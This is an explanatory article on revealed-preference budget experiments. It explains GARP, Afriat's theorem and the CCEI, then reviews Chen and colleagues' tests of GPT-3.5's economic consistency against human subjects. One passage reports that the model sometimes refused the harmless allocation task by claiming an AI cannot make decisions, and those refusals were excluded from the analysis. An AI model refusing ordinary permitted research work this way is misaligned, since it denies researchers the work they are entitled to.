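# Revealed-Preference and Budget-Allocation Experiments on Language Models

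## What does a budget experiment measure, and how is consistency scored?

Revealed preference is a method in economics for inferring what a chooser prefers from what it picks when other options were affordable. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to base consumer theory on observable purchases alone, rather than on utility, the unobservable quantity that consumers in economic models maximize. A budget experiment applies the method under controlled conditions. The experimenter asks a subject to divide a fixed sum between goods, repeats the task at different prices, and after enough rounds checks whether one unchanging set of preferences could explain all the answers. For decades the subjects were people and occasionally animals. Since 2023, economists have run the same experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

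The experiment measures whether a subject's choices are consistent, not whether they are sensible. A subject who spends every point on potato chips, whatever they cost, is perfectly consistent, and so is one who always gives all the money away.

### The task

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave a language model a standard laboratory version of the task. The subject divides 100 points between two goods, A and B, whose prices are given as exchange rates between points and goods. In one of their practice questions, each point put into asset A returns 0.80 dollars and each point put into asset B returns 0.20 dollars, so the price of a dollar is 1.25 points from A and 5 points from B. Putting 90 points in A and 10 in B yields 72 dollars from A and 2 from B, written as the bundle (72, 2). The budget line is the set of all bundles that use exactly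 100 points at these prices. It runs from 80 dollars of A and no B to 20 dollars of B and no A.

Each new round uses new exchange rates, drawn at random, which produce a new budget line. A run has 25 rounds. The two goods can be almost anything, and Chen and colleagues used four pairs: two risky assets of which only one pays out, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes.

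With a language model, the whole procedure is carried out in text, and the text given to the model is called the prompt. Chen and colleagues used a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the rest of the prompt, to tell the model to act as a human decision maker and come up with the solutions it liked most. For their main runs, they set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words, to 0. This makes the answers as close to deterministic as the setting allows.

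### From choices to contradictions

In each round, p is the set of prices, x is the bundle the subject takes, and p·x is what that bundle costs (price of A times quantity of A, plus the same for B). If another bundle y would have cost no more than x at those prices, the subject could have had y but took x, and economists call x *directly revealed preferred* to y. The preference is strict if y would have cost strictly less, since the subject could have had y and still had points left for more of both goods. A single choice therefore ranks the chosen bundle against every other bundle on or below the budget line, but gives no information about bundles above the line.

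If x is directly revealed preferred to y in one round, and y to z in another, then x is revealed preferred to z through a chain, even if x and z were never both affordable in the same round. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such chains from forming a contradictory loop. It requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, the subject never chose y in a round where x cost strictly less. Chen and colleagues note that with only two goods, checking pairs of choices is equivalent to checking chains. Longer chains start to matter with three or more goods.

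Two rounds are enough for a contradiction:

| Round | Prices of A and B | Bundle taken | Its cost | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (20, 40) | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (40, 20) | 100 | 80 |

In both rounds, the subject buys more of the more expensive good. In round 1 it takes (20, 40) although (40, 20) would have cost only 80, and in round 2 it takes (40, 20) although (20, 40) would have cost only 80. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other. A strong preference for B could explain the first choice, but not the switch to A in round 2, when B becomes cheap.

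### Afriat's theorem

GARP is important because of a theorem Sydney Afriat published in 1967, which states that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if a single well-behaved utility function explains all of them. A function explains a choice if it gives the chosen bundle at least as much utility as any other bundle the subject could have afforded. "Well-behaved" means continuous, concave and strictly increasing, so that more of either good is always better. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, some such condition is necessary because a subject who is indifferent between all bundles could make any choices at all, and a constant utility function would explain them.

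In the easy direction of the theorem, anyone who maximizes a strictly increasing utility function U passes GARP. Each revealed preference means that U is at least as high for the chosen bundle, and each strict one means that U is higher. A loop that violates GARP would therefore make some bundle's utility greater than itself. In the table above, U would have to rank (20, 40) both above and below (40, 20).

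The other direction is the surprising one. If the choices contain no contradictory loop, then it is possible to find two numbers for each round t, a utility level u and a positive weight λ (the worth of one extra point in that round), such that for every pair of rounds s and t

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

Given these numbers, we can define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest value of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t) across all rounds t. This function has all the required properties, and every observed choice maximizes it.

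To illustrate the construction, suppose the prices are those in the table, but the subject chooses (60, 20) in round 1 and (20, 60) in round 2. Each bundle costs 100 in its own round and would have cost 140 in the other, so neither is revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds. With both utility levels set to 0 and both weights set to 1, the inequalities hold with a slack of 40. The construction then gives, apart from a constant, U = min(A + 2B, 2A + B). On the first budget line, A + 2B equals 100, so U can be at most 100, and (60, 20) reaches that maximum. Likewise, (20, 60) maximizes U on the second line.

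Other utility functions would fit these two choices just as well. The theorem guarantees that at least one exists but doesn't identify which of them, if any, is related to how the subject decided. However, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that once a language model's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of those same choices could show that they fail to maximize a utility function.

### Scoring near misses

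GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single inconsistent choice in a long series is enough to fail it. *GARP-EFM* (2026), a paper on training prediction models with revealed-preference data, uses the choices of 154 consumers over 50 budgets each. Only 20 of them (13 percent) satisfy GARP, though most of the others' choices are far from random. Researchers therefore use graded scores, most often Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

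The CCEI scores consistency by making revealed preference harder to establish until the contradictions disappear. For a number e between 0 and 1, x counts as revealed preferred to y only if y would have cost no more than e times what the subject spent on x. At e = 1 this is the ordinary definition. As e falls, fewer comparisons count, so fewer loops of contradictory preferences can form. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the choices satisfy this weakened GARP, and it can be computed by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Choices that satisfy GARP score 1, though Andrews notes that exact ties in cost can let choices that violate it score 1 as well.

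In the table, each rejected bundle would have cost 80 of the 100 points. At e = 0.9, the chosen bundle still counts as preferred to any bundle that cost up to 90 points, so both comparisons count and the contradiction remains. At e = 0.80, each rejected bundle costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.80.

The two ratios need not be equal. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives a pair of contradictory choices in which one rejected bundle would have cost 0.5 of the budget and the other 0.8. As e falls from 1, the comparison at 0.8 drops out first, which breaks the loop, so the CCEI is 0.8. In a two-choice contradiction, the larger ratio always sets the score, and the smaller one has no effect even though it marks the more serious violation. Over a full run, each loop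 breaks in the same way, and the loop that needs the lowest e to break sets the score for the run.

In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) show that a CCEI of 0.95 means there is a utility function under which every chosen bundle is at least as good as any bundle more than 5 percent cheaper. They also show that, under such a function, the subject could not have reached the same utility in any round while saving materially more than 5 percent of the budget. Under any well-behaved utility function, there is at least one round in which the subject could have saved about 5 percent and reached the same utility.

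Empirical papers often shorten this to "the subject wasted 5 percent of its income". Echenique objects that waste implies a goal the subject could have reached for less money, and no single utility function can supply that goal when choices violate GARP. Treating the bundles themselves as the goal doesn't help, because the saving then depends on which prices are used. In his example, buying both bundles at the second round's prices saves 0.2 of the 2 units spent, while buying each bundle at the other round's prices saves 0.7. Polisson and Quah reply that they see no difficulty in interpreting the index. The disagreement is smaller than it may seem, since Echenique recommends Polisson and Quah's own careful wording in place of talk of waste.

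His other complaint is more serious because it concerns using the CCEI to rank choosers. Imagine two consumers, Alice and Bob, each with two incompatible sets of tastes. Over ten rounds, Alice follows the first set nine times and the second once, while Bob switches every round. Alice is much steadier by any ordinary standard, but both score exactly 0.8 because the index measures how bad the worst contradiction is, not how many there are. A gap between two averages, such as a model's and a group of people's, is therefore some evidence about who contradicts themselves more severely, but rather weak evidence about who does so more often.

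For this reason careful studies also report other indices:

- The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest subset of the choices that contains no contradiction (nine of ten for Alice, five of ten for Bob).
- The money pump index is the share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the subject's loops, which is 0.20 for the choices in the table and 0.35 for Echenique's pair, although both have a CCEI of 0.80.
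- The minimum cost index is based on the cheapest set of revealed-preference comparisons whose removal would break every loop.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, explains that the money pump index is less common than its appeal might suggest because it is hard to compute. The index averages over all loops, so computing it means listing them, and 25 choices allow more than a trillion possible loops of length ten alone. The CCEI takes only a quick search to compute, which Polisson and Quah give as the main reason for its popularity.

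### Why a test needs random choosers

A high consistency score is informative only if a low one was possible. If one budget line lies entirely above another, no bundle on the higher line was affordable in the round with the lower budget, so the two choices cannot contradict each other. Lines that meet only at a corner are nearly as uninformative. Whether a set of budgets can expose inconsistency depends on how often the lines cross and whether they cross near the bundles that subjects tend to choose.

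Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed the now-routine remedy of simulating many choosers who pick a point on each budget line uniformly at random, then calculating the share who violate GARP. That share is the power of the test. If most random choosers pass, a real subject's pass means very little.

Power varies widely between designs. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, describe an example with only two crossing budgets in which about 12 percent of random choosers would violate GARP. The figure was 75 percent for an actual experiment on generosity with eight budgets, and 91 percent for an experiment on gambles with more budgets. With the 25 random price pairs that Chen and colleagues used, 99.9 percent of simulated choosers fail, so passing by luck is nearly impossible.

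Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe predictive success, which is the share of real subjects who pass minus the share of random choosers who pass. In the generosity experiment, 91 percent of the students and 25 percent of the random choosers passed, so predictive success was 0.66. A value near zero would mean that the test did not distinguish the subjects from random choosers.

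Random choice is a weak benchmark because hardly anyone chooses at random. Real subjects' choices cluster, for instance at equal splits or at the ends of the budget line. Andreoni and colleagues point out that if the budget lines cross elsewhere, a test with excellent power against random choice may still be unlikely to catch real subjects' inconsistencies. Subjects can also pass by following a rule that has little to do with their tastes. When Harbaugh, Krause and Berry first tested the experiment in *GARP for Kids* (2001) on economics faculty and graduate students, most picked corner bundles and explained afterwards that they knew this would keep their choices consistent with GARP. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they wanted. Doing better than random choice therefore rules out noise but leaves many mundane explanations possible.

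### From household accounts to language models

Samuelson's original condition compared choices only in pairs, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of choices in 1950. Demuynck and Hjertstrand recount that both assumed the economist could observe a consumer's entire demand function, or what the consumer would buy at every possible price. Afriat's theorem required only a finite list of purchases. In 1982 Hal Varian gave a clear proof of the theorem, named the condition GARP, and provided a fast algorithm that let anyone with a table of prices and quantities test for it.

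Household spending records, the obvious source of data, turned out to be poor material for testing consistency. Market prices change little from year to year while incomes tend to rise, which pushes each budget line outside the last one. The records also group many goods into broad categories. Most households passed the test, as almost any household would have.

Experimenters could change prices as much as they liked. In a 1973 study, Raymond Battalio and colleagues made large price changes at the commissary of a psychiatric hospital and recorded what the patients bought. Between 5 and 50 percent of the patients violated the axioms, depending on how one allows for errors in the records. But tastes may change between purchases made weeks apart, and a change of taste looks just like an inconsistency.

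Later laboratory studies avoided this problem by presenting all the budgets in one sitting and then carrying out one chosen at random, so that every answer might count. Reinhard Sippel used this procedure with goods that his subjects actually consumed, and found that they often violated the axioms. Harbaugh and colleagues adapted it for 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and undergraduates. They offered eleven short lists of bundles of potato chips and fruit juice, because young children have trouble with the arithmetic of a budget. Each child took home the bundle they had chosen from one of the lists. Even the youngest group had about half as many violations as random choosers would.

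Animals were studied before children were. Starting in the 1970s, experimenters gave rats and pigeons a limited number of lever presses to get food, and varied how much food each press delivered. This was an easier test than the human one. Experimenters mainly checked whether the animals took less of a food when each press delivered less of it and they were given more presses to compensate, and more than four in five did. Researchers have since tested monkeys and even a nematode. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worms choose as if maximizing utility, and it distinguishes this "technical rationality" from psychological rationality, which concerns reasoning. A subject can have the first without the second. This distinction is easier to forget when the subject answers in fluent English than when it is a worm.

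Chen and colleagues extended these experiments to language models in 2023, and others soon followed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory presumes a single agent facing explicit budget sets, whereas in the language-model experiments a passage of text replaces the budget and the model's output replaces the bundle. A child choosing from eleven lists of snacks is plainly one chooser, but it is less clear what counts as one chooser when a program can answer as an economist in one conversation and as a teenager in the next. Andrews suggests fixing a single role for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within that role.

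## What did GPT-3.5 do when it was given budgets to spend?

The first study to test GPT's consistency with a budget experiment, by Chen and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2023. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time, because it was popular, stable and cheap. In their main experiment, they told the model at the start of every run to act as "a human decision maker". OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with stronger models, so its scores are mostly of historical interest. The experiment's design matters more because later studies built on it.

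### The instructions

Chen and colleagues sent their questions through OpenAI's API, which let them set the temperature and automate thousands of queries. Each message sent this way is labeled as system, user (from the person), or assistant (the model's side of the conversation).

In the system message, Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that there would be 25 rounds of decisions, that it had to answer in each, and that a missing answer would count as a random choice. They wanted to keep the model from replying that an AI language model cannot make decisions. It sometimes refused anyway, and they left those refusals out of the analysis.

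The researchers put the task's rules in an assistant message, as if the model had already stated them. For the risk task, these rules included the 50 percent chance that each asset would be the one that pays, and an instruction to list the points for A before those for B.

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 three comprehension questions about each task, 25 times each. In the risk task, the model had to give the probability that asset A pays, calculate the return from investing 90 points in A and 10 in B, and say whether a return of 72 dollars was possible. They report that it always answered correctly, which shows that it could recall the rules and do the multiplication.

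In the other three domains, one of the questions asked the model what it would choose and why, which has no correct answer. In each case, a point returned 0.80 units of the first good or 0.20 units of the second. In the sample replies, the model put 75 points into money today and 25 into money in a month, kept 80 points for itself and gave 20 to a stranger, and spent 70 points on meat and 30 on tomatoes.

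GPT-3.5's explanations were worse than its arithmetic. Its explanation for buying more meat was partly that meat is more expensive, although in that round meat cost 1.25 points per kilogram and tomatoes cost 5. Its stated reason for keeping 80 points was to maximize its own return, which would have meant keeping all 100. These explanations don't affect the consistency score.

### The budgets

Each decision question gave the two returns and asked, "What is your allocation?" The returns were random numbers between 0.10 and 1.00, rounded to two decimals, and at least one was 0.50 or more. A unit of either good therefore cost between 1 and 10 points, and a unit of the cheaper good cost at most 2.

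The 0.50 minimum makes the test more demanding. Without it, some budget lines would lie entirely beneath most of the others. If the returns are uniformly distributed over the permitted range, about 60% of pairs of lines cross with the minimum, compared with 50% without it. A run of 25 rounds contains 300 pairs, so close to 180 of them could in principle produce a contradiction.

Chen and colleagues asked the 25 questions consecutively, with the temperature set to 0. They did 100 runs in each of the four domains, totaling 10,000 decisions.

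### The four domains

Each domain follows an experiment first done with people. The risk task comes from a 2007 study by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues. Buying equal quantities of both assets removes all risk, while putting every point into the cheaper asset gives the highest average return. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* describes a similar task in which people use a mouse to divide tokens between two lotteries on a graph. Instead of a graph, GPT-3.5 was given a sentence containing two numbers.

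The time task follows a 2012 study by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger. The subject divides the points between dollars today and a check that can be cashed in one month. Few people would want to make the trade in the sample reply above, which puts 25 points toward a 5-dollar check in one month instead of 20 dollars today.

For the social task, Chen and colleagues drew on work by Andreoni and John Miller (2002) and by Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2007), in which subjects divide money between themselves and someone else. In the GPT version, the other person is anonymous, changes every round and gives no feedback, so generosity can't bring anything in return.

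The food task derives from Harbaugh and colleagues' experiment with potato chips and fruit juice. Human versions usually involve small amounts of real food. In *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, for instance, women chose among bundles of milk and cookies that the experimenters presented as real offers. GPT-3.5 chose between ham and tomatoes in quantities of up to 100 kilograms. It received nothing it chose, in this domain or the others, so its answers are comparable to a person's answers to hypothetical questions.

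### Near-perfect scores

| Domain | The two goods | Runs with no GARP violation (of 100) | Mean CCEI | Mean price response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Two assets, only one of which pays | 95 | 0.998 | -0.984 |
| Time | Money today, money in a month | 89 | 0.997 | -0.966 |
| Social | Money for oneself, money for a stranger | 81 | 0.997 | -0.951 |
| Food | Meat, tomatoes | 92 | 0.999 | -0.992 |

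In 357 of the 400 runs, a single utility function could explain all 25 choices. The other 43 runs contained only mild contradictions, and the averages in the table imply that their mean CCEI was about 0.98. The social domain had almost four times as many inconsistent runs as the risk domain, but its contradictions were smaller on average, so its mean score is almost the same. Rounding might explain some contradictions this small, since the sample replies are all in multiples of five points.

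Chance cannot explain these results, because 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP on budgets of this kind. Chen and colleagues also calculated how far each run's CCEI exceeded the average for random choices on the same budgets. The mean difference was between 0.274 and 0.281 in the four domains, which puts the average random score at about 0.72. A CCEI of 0.86 would therefore be only about halfway between the random average and full consistency, which scores 1.

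The random score also depends on the budgets, so the same CCEI can mean different things in different experiments. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, a study of how doctors divide money between themselves and others, 25,000 simulated random choosers had a mean CCEI of only 0.60.

Chen and colleagues also computed the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices, and GPT-3.5 was highly consistent on these too. The same model scored far lower when the researchers stated equivalent prices differently, so neither the budgets nor the model guaranteed high scores.

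### Did the model respond to prices?

A subject can be consistent while paying little attention to prices, for instance by always buying equal quantities of both goods. Chen and colleagues were concerned that GPT-3.5's choices might cluster at the ends of the budget line or in some other part of it, so they added a second measure, the price response.

The price response is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the 25 rounds in a run, one by the price of A relative to B and the other by the quantity of A relative to B. It is -1 if the model always buys relatively less of A when A becomes relatively more expensive, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The calculation uses logarithms of the ratios, which are undefined when the quantity of one good is zero, so the researchers adjusted such choices by 0.1 percent of the budget.

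The means in the table are all close to -1, and all 400 runs had a negative price response, so no run had equal quantities in every round. These results are weaker evidence of attention to prices than they seem, because the model answers in points and the measure uses quantities. A program that ignored the returns and always put 50 points into each good would get 40 units of A and 10 of B with returns of 0.80 and 0.20, and 10 of A and 40 of B with the returns reversed. It would always get less of the more expensive good because 50 points buy less of it, so its price response would be exactly -1. It would also satisfy GARP, since spending the same on both goods maximizes the product of the two quantities. A program that divided its points at random would also tend to have a negative price response, though a much weaker one.

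GPT-3.5 did not follow this 50-50 rule. In the sample replies it put between 70 and 80 points into the cheaper good, and the preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated from the full runs also imply that it spent more on whichever good was cheaper. But the replies also fit a different simple rule well, dividing the points in proportion to the two returns. With returns of 0.80 and 0.20, this gives 80 points to one good and 20 to the other. A program following this rule would have a CCEI of 1 and a price response of -1, because its choices maximize the sum of the square roots of the two quantities. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the model was weighing up two goods or just calculating a split from two numbers.

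### Are 100 runs 100 observations?

At temperature 0, the model should give the same answers whenever it receives the same questions. If all 100 runs in a domain had used the same list of prices, the runs would have been nearly identical, and the number without a violation would probably have been close to either 0 or 100. How much the 100 runs add to a single run therefore depends on whether the prices changed between runs.

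Each run almost certainly had its own prices, although Chen and colleagues do not say so directly in the appendix. They note there that the returns "differ across rounds", but not whether they also differ across runs. In a summary published in January 2025, they refer to "multiple repetitions of the same decision tasks", which could suggest a single list of prices. But in describing the power check, they write that the simulated choosers faced "randomly generated budget sets in the same way" as GPT and the human subjects. They also calculated a separate random-choice score for the budgets in each run, which would be unnecessary if all runs had the same budgets. The results also support this conclusion, as between 81 and 95 runs per domain had no violations.

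The runs therefore differ mainly because their prices differ. Each run independently tests the model on a new random list of budgets, and 100 runs are enough to estimate how this model, with this prompt, would score on another such list. But the runs all come from one program following one set of instructions, so they lack the variation in tastes, attention and arithmetic found among 100 people. The small statistical error around the mean of 0.998 is no guide to how another model, or another prompt, would score.

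Another power check shows how alike the runs were. Chen and colleagues created 10,000 artificial subjects, each with 25 choices drawn at random from different runs. If the runs had reflected different tastes, these mixtures should have contained many contradictions, as similar mixtures of human choices did. For GPT-3.5, only 7.9 percent of the mixtures violated GARP in the risk domain, 26.3 percent in the time domain, 26.0 percent in the social domain and 8.5 percent in the food domain, compared with 5, 11, 19 and 8 percent of the actual runs. In the food domain, choices taken from many runs were almost as consistent as choices from a single run, as one would expect if the model applied much the same rule every time.

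### Adding randomness

Temperature 0 removes most of the chance variation that might lead the model to answer similar questions differently, which makes consistency easier. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and at temperature T selects it with a probability proportional to exp(z_i/T). As T approaches 0, the probability of selecting the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At T = 1, the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities, so by chance it can give different, even contradictory, answers to the same question.

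At higher temperatures, mean CCEI stayed close to its level at temperature 0 in all four domains, and the price responses did not differ significantly. The estimated preferences had the same averages, although some varied more from run to run. The higher temperatures apparently affected the wording of the replies more than the numbers in them, which would happen if the model gave nearly all of the probability to one allocation or a few very similar ones.

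GPT-3.5 failed to answer the question more often at higher temperatures. These invalid responses made up 4.7 percent of the total at temperature 0.5 and 9.8 percent at temperature 1, and Chen and colleagues calculated the scores from the valid answers alone. If they dropped individual rounds, a typical run at temperature 1 would have had 22 or 23 choices instead of 25, and about a fifth fewer pairs of choices that could contradict each other. That would make the test slightly easier to pass, though still hard to pass by chance. More importantly, the scores at temperature 1 describe the model only when it gave a usable answer.

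## Are language models more consistent than people?

Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people. They compared it with a new sample of Americans who did the same task, and with average scores from earlier experiments. The new sample is much better evidence because only those people faced budgets drawn in the same way as the model's.

### The same task for 347 Americans

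In July 2023, Chen and colleagues recruited a representative US sample of 347 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. About half were women, and about a third were older than 54. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the task. Judging by the counts in their regression tables, 115 people got the version described in the previous section, which states prices as "1 point = X dollars" (the units-per-point wording). Another 111 got the points-per-unit wording, which states the same prices as "Y points = 1 dollar". The other 121 got an option-list format and chose from 11 allocations on each budget line.

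People received almost exactly the same instructions as GPT-3.5. Each person made 25 decisions in each of the four domains, 100 in total, with the domains in random order. They also answered comprehension questions and were warned that mistakes might end their participation. The median time for the whole study was 30.5 minutes, or about 18 seconds per decision, including time spent on the instructions.

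Everyone who finished received 6 dollars. Chen and colleagues then drew one person in 30 for a bonus and carried out one of that person's 100 decisions, drawn at random. Each decision had one chance in 3,000 of affecting someone's pay. A decision could earn the person at most 100 dollars, so its expected value was at most about 3 cents. The food choices were hypothetical, and a person got 50 dollars if one of them was drawn.

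| Domain | People's mean CCEI | People with no GARP violation (of 115) | People's mean price response | GPT-3.5's lead in mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 70 | -0.826 | 0.018 |
| Time | 0.985 | 91 | -0.788 | 0.012 |
| Social | 0.967 | 60 | -0.681 | 0.030 |
| Food | 0.963 | 50 | -0.673 | 0.036 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher in every domain, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). It also did better on the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices, though Chen and colleagues report significance for these only at a looser threshold (p < 0.1).

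The people also did well, and between 43 and 79 percent of them never violated GARP. On a scale where the random choosers' average of about 0.72 is 0 and perfect consistency is 100, people scored between 87 and 95, and GPT-3.5 scored about 99. The people who did violate GARP had average scores between 0.93 and 0.95 before this rescaling, depending on the domain.

People were most consistent in the time domain, probably because many of them followed a simple rule. Chen and colleagues estimated preferences from the subjects' pooled choices, and these are close to the preferences of someone who puts every point wherever the return is higher, today or in a month. Such a person maximizes total dollars and can't violate GARP.

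People's weaker price responses don't show that they chose badly. Someone who always gives a stranger exactly as much as they keep has a price response of 0 but is perfectly consistent. Concern for fairness is common in such tasks. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022), 148 people divided hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend, and 63 of them said they had tried to share it fairly.

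### Scores from earlier experiments

Chen and colleagues also gathered average CCEIs from earlier studies of people, including both experiments and household spending data. These ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.918. GPT-3.5 scored well above that mean, but so did the 115 Americans, whose lowest average was 0.963. Scoring above the mean of earlier studies therefore doesn't set the model apart from people who did the same task.

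The best-known human experiments differ in size and difficulty. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked whether generosity could be expressed as a well-behaved preference ordering, and gave most of their students only eight budgets. In 2007, Raymond Fisman and colleagues studied the same question with 50 budgets per person, and Syngjoo Choi and colleagues used the same number to study choices between risky assets. Subjects in both experiments chose by clicking on a budget line on a screen, which was fast enough for each person to make the number of choices needed for individual analysis. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2010 draft, published 2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues then gave the graphical task to a panel of more than 2,000 Dutch households. The hardest of these tests is a 2014 experiment by David Ahn and colleagues, which had three assets instead of two. *Ever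 since Ellsberg* (2026) describes it as a sequence of 50 portfolio problems, and *GARP-EFM* uses its data, the choices of 154 consumers.

| Experiment | People | Goods | Budgets | No violation | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 142 students | Money for oneself and for another | 8 | 91% | Above 0.99 |
| Harbaugh and colleagues | 31 second graders | Potato chips, fruit juice | 11 lists | 26% | 0.93 |
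| | 42 sixth graders | Same | 11 lists | 62% | 0.96 |
| | 55 undergraduates | Same | 11 lists | 65% | 0.94 |
| Choi and colleagues | Dutch household panel | Two risky assets | 25 | About 10% | 0.881 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 154 people | Three assets | 50 | 13% | (not comparable) |

These scores come from tests of very different difficulty. Eight budgets contain 28 pairs of choices that could contradict each other, 25 budgets contain 300, and 50 contain 1,225. Because the worst contradiction sets the CCEI, an extra round can lower a person's score but cannot raise it. With three goods, people can also fail through longer loops of choices in which no two contradict each other directly. Of the 13 students in the eight-budget experiment who violated GARP, nine would have passed with a tiny change in their choices, and Andreoni and Miller count more than 98 percent of their subjects as consistent.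 The same students might have scored much lower on 50 budgets. Harbaugh and colleagues similarly warn that a child who passes their test might well fail a more rigorous one.

Groups of people can score very differently even on tests of similar difficulty. Choi and colleagues' Dutch experiment and Chen and colleagues' American one both had 25 rounds with two risky assets. In both, every budget line met at least one axis at 50 or more and neither axis beyond 100. Yet the Dutch participants averaged 0.881 and the Americans 0.980. That gap is more than five times GPT-3.5's lead over the Americans in the same domain.

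The Dutch and American scores could differ because the Dutch chose on a graph instead of answering in numbers, or because the Americans had signed up for paid online studies and faced comprehension questions. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered. Scores also varied within the Dutch sample, where older people scored about 0.05 lower on average than young people, and people with low incomes about 0.03 lower than people with high incomes. The size of a model's lead therefore depends heavily on which people it is compared with and how they answered.

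### One program and 115 people

The statistical tests treat GPT-3.5's 100 runs and the 115 Americans as two samples of choosers, although the runs all came from one program. People were mostly consistent individually, but when Chen and colleagues mixed choices from different people, 95.4 to 99.8 percent of the mixtures violated GARP, depending on the domain. GPT-3.5's runs were largely consistent with each other, and at most about 26 percent of their mixtures violated GARP.

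The estimated preferences show the same contrast. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters. One, α, is the weight on the first good, and the other, ρ, measures how readily the chooser gives up one good for the other. In the social domain, the function is

U = [α x^ρ + (1 − α) y^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where x is the person's own payment and y is the stranger's. People's weights on their own payment averaged 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The runs averaged 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

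In all four domains, the pooled estimates for GPT-3.5 were between 0.50 and 0.52 for α and between 0.46 and 0.52 for ρ. If both parameters are one half, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to the two returns. The model roughly followed this formula both when dividing money with a stranger and when buying ham and tomatoes. Few people would treat those two decisions alike, and anyone who did would find it easier to be consistent.

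In the time domain, 89 of GPT-3.5's 100 runs had no violation, compared with 79 percent of people, who each did the task once. A closer human counterpart to the 100 runs would be one person who did the task 100 times. Some of the people who had no violation might do as well nearly every time, and others might have been unusually careful that once. To tell them apart, we would need to know how well a person's score on one run predicts their score on the next.

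### How repeatable is a person's score?

A person's consistency score on one test predicts their score on the next rather badly. Nitsch and colleagues examined eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants, three from their own experiments and five from published ones. They calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than measurement error. By the standard they adopted, a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything higher is good or excellent.

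The CCEI did not reach good reliability in any dataset. Where people had done the task only once, Nitsch and colleagues compared the two halves of each person's choices. Reliability was 0.26 for the 2007 risk experiment, 0.50 for the Dutch panel and 0.41 for the experiment with three assets. In their own experiments, people repeated the task, and reliability ranged from 0.28 to 0.63. It was 0.51 when people repeated the task five months later, about the same as when they repeated it in one session.

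Nitsch and colleagues gave each person the same kind of sharing decision as a graph, a slider and a list of bundles. Agreement between the three versions ranged from 0.07 to 0.41, so a person who scored well on one often did not stand out on another.

They argue that the main cause is that people differ little. Most people score high, which leaves few lasting differences for a test to detect. Predicting that everyone would get the population average was about twice as accurate as predicting each person's score from their own earlier one. Letting people revise some of their choices improved neither consistency nor reliability, which is evidence against the idea that careless mistakes were hiding real differences.

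That explanation may not hold everywhere. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* reports a correlation of −0.033 between people's CCEIs on two sets of choices, and finds that a lack of variation between people did not cause the low correlation. The Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices correlated more strongly across the two sets, at 0.30 and 0.35. The study suggests that these indices are less sensitive to outliers than the CCEI.

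Unreliable individual scores are a serious problem for ranking people by consistency or claiming that a model is more consistent than a particular person. They matter less when comparing averages, because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out over 115 people. If people really differ little, the group average is even easier to estimate. The results of Nitsch and colleagues therefore don't overturn the measured gap between GPT-3.5 and the Americans, but they make it hard to say how many of those Americans could match the model over repeated runs.

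### Slips, fatigue and pay

A single slip can lower a person's CCEI substantially. Suppose someone intends to divide her points in proportion to the two returns in every round, which would give a perfect score. In a round with returns of 0.80 and 0.20, she means to put 80 points in A and 20 in B, but she swaps the numbers and gets 16 units of each. In another round, with returns of 0.50 and 0.28, she puts 64 points in A and 36 in B, which gives her 32 units of A and about 10 of B. This second bundle would have taken about 90 points in the first round, and the bundle of 16 and 16 would have taken about 89 points in the second. The two choices therefore contradict each other, and her CCEI is at most about 0.90, even though she made 24 of her 25 choices as intended.

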